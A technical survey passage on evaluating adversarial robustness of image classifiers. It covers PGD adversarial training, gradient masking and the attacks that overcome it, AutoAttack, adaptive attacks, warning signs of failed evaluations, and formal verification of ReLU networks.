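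After training directly on FGSM images, the network built by Kurakin's group classified 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of 8 correctly, but only 76.6% of clean images. The group called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, and one step is a simple, predictable transformation, so the pattern it adds differs between classes in ways that a network can learn to recognise. The network then classifies the image partly by its perturbation.

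Kurakin and colleagues said that a label had leaked for an image if the network correctly classified the adversarial version computed from the true label but misclassified a corresponding version computed without it. The effect disappeared with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps give a more varied result. Because of label leaking, they recommended against using FGSM to test robustness.

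Accuracy above the clean level is an obvious sign of leaking, but leaking can also inflate a score by less than that. The group re-examined an adversarially trained digit classifier from 2014 and found that it leaked up to 79 labels in 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

They also tried training on iterative adversarial images, but the network did not become robust. The training was slow and considerably lowered accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

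### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues did get iterative training to work, on the much smaller images of MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR10. They started by writing down what a robust network should minimise. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Theirs looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

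The attacker looks for the perturbation that gives the inner maximum of the loss, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to minimize that maximum. Earlier methods fit the same formula as approximate solutions to the inner problem. FGSM, for example, maximizes a linear approximation of the loss. If the true inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it. Training can't guarantee this by itself, because it uses only the loss that the search reaches, which may be lower than the true maximum.

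To improve the weights, the trainer needs the derivative of the inner maximum with respect to θ. It isn't obvious how to get it, because the worst perturbation itself shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says that the shift can be ignored under certain conditions. If the loss is smooth in the weights and only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

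$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,y) = \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x+\delta^*,y).$$

This justifies a simple training loop that runs PGD on each image, holds the resulting perturbation fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their piecewise linear units have kinks where no derivative exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands on one. A bigger problem is that PGD may return only a local maximum. They then apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations where that maximum is the highest point, and conclude that training at least lowers the loss at the adversarial input PGD found.

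A training step that lowers the loss at the perturbation the search found may raise the loss at another. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and the attacker can choose between two perturbations, A with loss 3 − θ and B with loss 2 + θ. At θ = 0 the worst case is A, and raising θ would reduce its loss. If the search finds only B, training lowers θ instead. Moving θ to −0.1 lowers the loss at B from 2 to 1.9 but raises the maximum loss from 3 to 3.1.

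Even if the search is perfect, a training step can fail to lower the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie. At θ = 0.5, A and B both have a loss of 2.5, and any change to θ raises the loss of one of them. This contradicts the paper's corollary that a step against a non-zero gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. In practice, each training step averages over many images, and PGD starts from a new random point each time it sees an image, so it can find A one time and B another. The group's evidence that the method works is experimental, as the loss on adversarial inputs fell steadily during training.

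### One hundred thousand restarts

In its main experiment on whether PGD gets near the inner maximum, the group took five test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each, continuing every run until its loss levelled off. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no run far above the rest. These losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. In smaller sets of 20 runs, the loss rose quickly from almost any starting point and flattened after a few steps.

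The ℓ2 distance between two end points was about what one would expect for two random points in the ball, and the angle between them was close to 90°. Two directions chosen independently at random in 784 dimensions, one per pixel of an MNIST image, are typically within about 2° of a right angle. So the end point of one run gives almost no information about the direction in which another will end. Some of the distance may be left over from the random starts, since a pixel whose derivative is zero never moves from its starting value. The adversarially trained MNIST network probably has many such pixels, because pixel values below a threshold have no effect on the output of its first layer.

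Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The group also found adversarial perturbations that point against the input gradient of the original image, even though a linear approximation predicts that the loss will fall in those directions. Similarly, at the corner (−1, 1) of the two-variable example in the previous section, the gradient at the starting point predicts a loss of −0.5, but the actual loss is 2.5.

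Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the similar final losses that PGD is a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find significantly better maxima. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every such attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it, even though unlimited computation could.

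Madry and his colleagues cautioned that their experiment "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a certain peak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts lead there. About 90% of the time, the whole experiment would miss a peak that only one start in a million reaches. Such a peak need not be narrow, because a region half as wide as the ball along each of 784 pixels fills only about one part in 10²³⁶ of the ball's volume. Gradients do lead the search into regions that random sampling would never hit, but only if the slope around those regions points toward them.

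### Accuracy falls as the search grows

The group then measured the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on test images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. Longer searches and more restarts lowered accuracy further.

| MNIST, robust accuracy | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

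The lightest PGD test therefore missed failures on at least 390 of the 10,000 test images. By comparison, FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%.

On CIFAR10, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the group trained the same large network in three different ways.

| CIFAR10, training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
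|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows Kurakin's findings in a more extreme form. The network scores higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking, and misclassifies every image under PGD. Training on PGD images lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points, but the network then classifies nearly half of the attacked images correctly.

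Iterative training succeeded here but failed for Kurakin's group, possibly because of network size, which Mądry and colleagues stress. Some small networks they trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they learned normally when trained on clean images. Larger networks did better. But Kurakin's group used ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR10 and much larger images, and mixed clean images into every batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

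Robust accuracy counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly after every run, so one successful attack among 20 runs is enough to count it as a failure. This is why, in the MNIST table, 19 more runs find failures on another 280 images, even though the restart experiment shows that all runs end at nearly the same loss.

If the network gets an image wrong once the loss exceeds 0.70, and the final losses follow a bell curve around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the losses would look concentrated on a plot, but about 2.3% of runs would still exceed 0.70. One run would probably miss the failure, but the chance of finding it rises to 37% with 20 runs and 99% with 200. If the losses for another image centre on 0.20 with the same spread, no realistic number of restarts will make a difference. Restarts therefore lower the accuracy by finding failures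 on borderline images, which can happen without any run reaching an unusually high loss.

The restart experiment covered five images, while the accuracy figures cover 10,000. The stronger test changed the outcome for about 4% of the MNIST images, so a random sample of five would include none of those images about 82% of the time.

In the restart experiment, every run continued until its loss levelled off, but a 7-step run on CIFAR10 may stop while the loss is still rising. The drop in accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8% with more steps therefore shows only that 7 steps were too few for some images.

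### Later attacks on the same networks

The group invited other researchers to break its networks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, published their training code and network design but at first kept the weights of one network secret. Attackers without the weights reduced its accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October 2017 and in November began ranking attacks that used them. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10 challenge*, did the same for the larger colour images. The secret networks were separately trained copies, so their scores differ slightly from those in the paper. For example, a single 100-step run reduces accuracy to 92.52% on the secret MNIST network and 91.8% on the paper's network.

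| Attack on the secret network | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, 1 start (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR10) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, several starts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| MultiTargeted, 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |

The MNIST ranking stayed open until 2022, and its strongest attack, from August 2021, lowered the network's accuracy to 88.00%. Almost four years of new attacks had found failures on about 160 more test images than PGD with 50 restarts found at the beginning. Increasing PGD's starts from one to 50 had made a bigger difference, about 290 images. The Square Attack, a later entry, lowered accuracy to 88.25% without using gradients, so the remaining robustness does not seem to depend on misleading gradients.

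*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which is ordinary PGD except that it targets a different wrong class at each restart instead of always raising the highest wrong score. The paper's simplest example has one input number and three classes with linear scores. Moving the input right favours one wrong class and moving it left favours the other, but only the second overtakes the correct class within the budget. A search that follows the highest wrong score goes right or left depending on where it starts, and with two random starts it finds the failure 75% of the time. Two searches that each target a different wrong class always find it.

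Ordinary PGD did just as well on MNIST once Gowal and colleagues had tuned its settings, lowering robust accuracy to 88.21%. They reported that the usual method, fixed sign steps on cross-entropy, was never the best choice for any dataset or network they had tested in the previous year. For these two networks, the conjecture holds up fairly well if "PGD" means a carefully tuned search with many restarts. A single run with standard settings overestimated robust accuracy by three to four and a half points.

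Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a reason to doubt the restart experiment. They attacked Mądry's networks with Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and, whenever progress slows, halves it and returns to the best point found so far. They compared it with 1,000-step runs of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes. The fixed-step runs levelled off, but on both networks Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than any of them, so a loss can stop rising before it reaches a maximum. The 100,000 similar losses may partly reflect where a search with fixed steps tends to stall, rather than how high the peaks are. Auto-PGD also relies only on gradients, so it is a direct, if modest, counterexample to the strict form of the conjecture.

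Every figure in this history is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. But after the first attacks with many restarts, the limits for these two networks fell by less than two points, while other defences were collapsing. In 2020, Croce and Hein described adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. Its results on CIFAR10 have improved a great deal since. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, lists a 2023 network trained on 20 million additional synthetic images at 67.31% robust accuracy for the same budget, and a 2024 network at 68.94%.

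## When does the search miss adversarial inputs that exist?

Mądry's two networks held up, but many other defences of the same period lost nearly all of their robust accuracy. Many adversarial inputs existed for those defences, but PGD had missed them. The cause was often gradient masking and sometimes only that the search was too short, and each cause has a different remedy.

### Gradients lost to rounding

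Rounding can stop PGD when a network is very sure of its answer, as in the earlier example with a lead of 110, and it does harm at much smaller leads too. With z for the scores and p for the probabilities, Croce and Hein write the input gradient of cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Every term has a factor that shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct class y. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 20. The wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. The correct class has the rest, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores its probability as exactly 1. The factor p_y − 1 then becomes zero, which removes the first term but not the second.

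The search now follows only the wrong class's score, so it can move a pixel in the wrong direction. If raising a pixel by one unit raises the wrong score by 4 and the correct score by 6, the search should lower that pixel, but the rounded gradient makes it raise the pixel instead. Once the lead reaches about 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware handles very small numbers, the second term also rounds to zero and the search stops.

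This can happen without any change in the network's predictions. Multiplying every score by 100 turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 100 but keeps the classes in the same order. Croce and Hein found that nearly all entries of a published CIFAR10 network's gradient were zero at the original scale, and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective. In their main test, a search on cross-entropy lowered this network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a targeted search on a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

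That other loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to ignore the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the first class is correct, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of −0.5, and so do scores of 200, 100 and 0. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the network is wrong. It needs at least three classes, and it works poorly when the scores are all nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

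*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports both problems in published defences, which it re-tested on 100 images each. Training with defensive distillation saturates a classifier's output layer. The original attack left 95% of the images correctly classified, and computing the loss from the scores instead of the softmax probabilities cut this to 1%. Another defence, which rejects unfamiliar inputs, gave nearly equal scores away from the training data. Against this defence, an attack with the DLR loss left 20% robust accuracy and one with cross-entropy left 2%, so no single loss is safe for every network.

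### Layers without a useful derivative

Some defences add a component, before or inside the network, that has no usable derivative. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker who knows the network completely, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The remaining two used adversarial training, and the researchers could not push their accuracy below the published figures.

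| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Jumps between levels | 50% | 0% |
| Image compression, quilting and similar | No derivative, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros, while 0.71 becomes seven ones followed by three zeros. The encoding's derivative is zero within a level and undefined at the jumps between levels, so the gradient cannot show that a slightly larger change to the pixel value would alter what the network receives.

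The group's remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence, including its jumps, on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the layer that causes the jumps with a smooth function that resembles it. If the layer only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but still useful over many steps. Attacks that also used the smooth function on the forward pass were much less effective, and they failed completely against one defence.

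The search can also miss adversarial inputs when a network makes random choices, because the gradient from a single run can have the wrong sign. Suppose a pixel's derivative is normally distributed across those choices, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single run then gives the wrong sign about 42% of the time, and the average of 100 runs about 2% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses such an average for every step. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding as a defense, had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT, and counted the attack on an image as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

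PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts an image to raise its probability under a generative model before classifying it. Differentiating through the repetitions multiplies so many factors together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. BPDA avoids this long calculation by computing the gradient as if the adjustments left the image unchanged.

Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Mądry's network, which used no encoding, kept 47% at the same budget. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the encoded network never trained on the perturbations it would have learned from.

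### Many peaks and too few tries

The search can get trapped even when the loss has good derivatives everywhere, as in the two-variable example, where one start led to the wrong corner. Logit pairing is the best-documented case in real networks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty during training that pushes a network to give similar scores to two paired images. In the full version, one image is an adversarial copy of the other. The paper reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. It also proposed versions that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing pairs ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores.

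In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks with these penalties and varied the settings of PGD. The budget was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger attacks took 200 steps of about 0.2. Each figure is the robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Training | Default PGD, 1 start | Larger and more steps, 1 start | The same, 10,000 starts |
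|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, the better step settings and the restarts each lowered accuracy under attack by a little over 30 points. Plots of the loss around individual images showed many local maxima. For some images, only a small share of the 10,000 starts ended at a high loss.

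Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST, where it was as accurate as adversarial training even under the strongest attack. On larger images, stronger attacks removed most of its accuracy. A network that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% accuracy under a ten-step attack to 3.6% under one with 400 steps and 100 starts. Mosbach and colleagues also report that another group reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with the method to 0.6%.

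Sometimes the search takes too few steps. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its paper tested it with ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps, robust accuracy dropped from 48% to zero.

### An attack with nothing to tune

All these repairs require someone to notice that the search has gone wrong. Croce and Hein wanted a test that would give good results without anyone choosing settings. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the most troublesome setting, the step size, automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then.

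The search that bounced between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.35) raised the loss only on every other step, so this rule would have detected the bouncing. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. But the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.47% with the best fixed-step version and from 54.00% to 48.53% with Auto-PGD. On most of the networks where a fixed step size won, the best step was 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks mask their gradients and that PGD with such large steps works more like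 a random search.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two older methods and counts an image as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, run against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest failure instead of the largest loss, also against nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that help and uses no gradients. It may query the network 5,000 times.

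Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random networks from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One MNIST network's robust accuracy dropped from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a test with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also found lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine random defences they tried, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

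Much of this comes from the variety of attacks. On one CIFAR10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the version with the DLR loss left none. Across all the non-random networks, the DLR version was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks, whereas FAB was up to 59 points behind and Square Attack up to 70.

### Benchmark scores since AutoAttack

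RobustBench runs AutoAttack on the networks that researchers submit, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. The ranking lists each network's AutoAttack result next to its best known robust accuracy, which can be lower if someone finds a better attack. It also marks evaluations that look unreliable.

*Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the CIFAR10 table from 2024 or later. The top entry is a 2023 network trained with 50 million synthetic images, at 71.07% for a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is higher than the two RobustBench entries in the previous section, but newer networks may well have beaten it since.

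Scores from different papers are hard to compare with those in such a table. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation. This makes its scores about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, a larger difference than the 0.38 points between the top two entries in the preserved table. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the full set of attacks, but on 1,024 images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for a sample of that size is about three points either way.

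Software errors can also make the search miss adversarial inputs. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when that point was harmless and an earlier one had fooled the network. In their re-test of a defence based on random image transformations, this happened for 33% of the images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader problem, in which researchers compare attacks that were tested on different networks, with unchecked code and unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result.

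### Attacks built for one defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) show how many adversarial inputs a standard attack can miss. They chose 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers already included adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, but these were often just reused from an attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

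One of the 13 adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the scores shift too much. Ordinary PGD does badly here because it drives the network to an unusually high confidence, and the detector picks that up. Attacks that look for the nearest failure do badly too, since they stop close to the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD and changed what it was trying to achieve. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduces its scores:

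$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \|z(x+\delta) - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The perturbed images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the group also averaged this objective over random noise, the detector caught none. The defence's paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. PGD could always have found these inputs, but the usual loss led it to inputs that the detector rejects.

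Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately breaks the gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can change which units are on and make the loss jump. The gradient describes only the small region around the current point, not the jumps at its edge. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations for each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

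Croce and Hein had tested the same defence with AutoAttack, which lowered its accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.44%, while FAB found no adversarial inputs. When they gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. AutoAttack therefore showed that the defence was weak but, if the two networks were comparable, still overestimated its accuracy by at least 18 points. This fits the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to work out why the standard search fails.

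### Signs that the search has failed

An evaluator who doesn't have a better attack can still look for results that a working search would not produce. Athalye and colleagues list several, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turns them into a longer checklist:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD. The iterative search has probably got stuck.
- An attack without gradients, or one made on another network, succeeds more often than PGD, although PGD has more information.
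- Random sampling finds a failure in the ball of an image for which PGD found none.
- A larger budget does not produce more failures, or a very large one leaves some images correctly classified.
- Doubling the number of steps finds more failures, so the original number was too small.

The check with a large budget can show that an attack has missed adversarial inputs. With pixels between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The network gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for every image of any other class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%, and if accuracy under an attack is higher, the attack has missed failures that exist. The original paper on one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had reported that attacks with a budget of 0.5 failed to bring accuracy on MNIST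 down to zero.

Pintor and colleagues made the checks more automatic by measuring the search itself.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more within a tiny distance of the input | Averaging, as in EOT |
| Discarded success | An earlier point fooled the network but the last one does not | Keep the best point |
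| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the loss's whole range | More steps or a different step size |
| Attack on a simplified copy | The input fools the copy but not the real network | Attack the whole defence |
| Trapped search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

These tests showed at least one sign for each of seven defences with known flaws. They showed none for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network.

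A warning sign can show that an attack was weak without showing that the defence is worthless. In Mosbach's MNIST tests, logit squeezing had 54.1% accuracy under a gradient-free attack called SPSA and 70.6% under default PGD, which correctly pointed to a bad evaluation. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained network, lowering accuracy to 92.9% rather than 95.2%, and that network still had 88.0% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. Pintor and colleagues similarly call the evaluations of six well-known robust networks unreliable because attacks with an unlimited budget failed on some of the ten images they tried. Those attacks did get stuck, but this alone doesn't show that they missed adversarial inputs within a budget of 8.

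The convergence check can also mislead, because the loss can level off below the highest value an attack can reach. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested small networks with 20 steps and three restarts, and concluded that 20 steps were enough because the loss levelled off. The loss also levelled off in Croce and Hein's fixed-step runs, but at a lower value than Auto-PGD reached.

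Passing every check doesn't prove that a network is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that completely ineffective defences probably exist that would pass its whole list. Random starts would almost never land in the region described earlier, which is half as wide as the ball along each pixel. If the loss outside such a region doesn't indicate where the region is, more steps, more restarts, random sampling and gradient-free attacks will all miss it. With a larger perturbation budget, the search would find other failures and accuracy would fall to zero, so the network would pass that check too. Ruling out such a region requires proving a bound that holds at every point of the ball.

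## How far is the search from the proven worst case?

PGD bounds the worst case from one side only, since the loss it reaches may be too low and the robust accuracy it reports may be too high. A verifier gives the opposite bound by proving that the loss, or the margin, stays below some value at every point in the ball. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof rules out every wrong answer, and it can't be higher than true robust accuracy. If PGD leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified and a verifier proves 45 of them safe, true robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The remaining 15 of those 60 images are undecided, because either PGD missed a failure or the verifier's bound was too loose.

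### A network small enough to solve by hand

Most verifiers deal with networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a perturbation (a, b) with an ℓ∞ budget of 1, and a network with two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,a-b).$$

The correct class always scores 2.5 and the wrong class scores h₁ + h₂, so the margin is M = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5 and the network fails when M is positive.

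Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound M. It calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and M is at most 1.5, which doesn't rule out a failure. This bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that h₁ reaches 2 only when b = 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only when b = −1. If both units are on, their sum is 2a, and if only one is on, the sum is a + b or a − b. None of these can exceed 2, so the largest margin is −0.5 and the network is safe.

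We can get a tighter bound by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For inputs z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than z/2 + 1. When we add the two lines, b cancels and leaves a + 2. This means M is at most 0.5, which is still not enough for a proof.

Splitting the problem into cases proves that M is at most −0.5. If the first unit is off, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so M is at most −0.5. If the first unit is on, then h₁ = a + b, but the line for h₂ still allows a margin of 0.5. Splitting this case by whether the second unit is on lowers the limit to −0.5 in both halves.

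| Method | What it establishes about the largest margin | Largest budget it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, starting where both units are off | At least −2.5 | None |
| PGD, any other start | At least −0.5 | None |
| Interval arithmetic | At most 1.5 | 0.625 |
| One line per unit | At most 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Lines with case splitting | At most −0.5 | 1.25 |

PGD gets stuck at −2.5 from a quarter of random starts, because the gradient is zero when both units are off. The nearest failures lie just beyond a distance of 1.25, and interval arithmetic certifies only half that distance as safe.

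### Why exact answers are expensive

If n ReLUs could each be on or off somewhere in the ball, splitting on them gives up to 2ⁿ cases. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed failure is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one or rules one out for every network.

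One test set in the yearly verification competition illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the construction in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each input number stands for a true-or-false variable. A condition such as "p or q or not r" can become the unit max(0, r − p − q), which is zero for inputs of 0 and 1 exactly when the condition holds. Other units reject fractional inputs, because setting every variable to one half would otherwise satisfy every condition. An input that produces the forbidden output is then a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly, and computer scientists widely believe that no method can do that.

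Exact verifiers therefore try to avoid most of the cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate the network into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give these to a commercial solver. Suppose a unit has input z, output y and proven limits l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. The translation adds a switch s that must be 0 or 1:

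$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,s, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-s).$$

The constraints force y to be 0 when s = 0 and to equal z when s = 1. Everything else in the network is already linear, and so are the constraints that define an ℓ∞ ball, so the solver can search the ball for an input at which a wrong class scores highest. Any such input is adversarial. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, the ball contains no adversarial input.

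A unit needs no switch if its limits show that it is always on or always off in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues first compute limits with interval arithmetic, which is quick, and use a slower method only for the units it leaves undecided. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1, this left an average of 121 undecided units per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. A network of the same design trained on PGD images had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs but took only 15 seconds per CIFAR10 image, at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Verification time depends less on the network's size than on how many units and wrong classes the quick limits settle.

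A wide gap between attack and proof is therefore poor evidence that a network is fragile. For another MNIST network, with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues could show only that robust accuracy was between 69.2% and 85.6%. They then set to zero the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but the range for robust accuracy narrowed to between 81.7% and 85.0%.

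### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The strongest current tools extend the straight-line method used on the two-unit network. CROWN, a bound-propagation algorithm, works backwards from the margin through the layers. It replaces each undecided unit with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until the bound is a linear function of the input. The maximum of that function over an ℓ∞ ball has a simple formula, which FGSM also uses.

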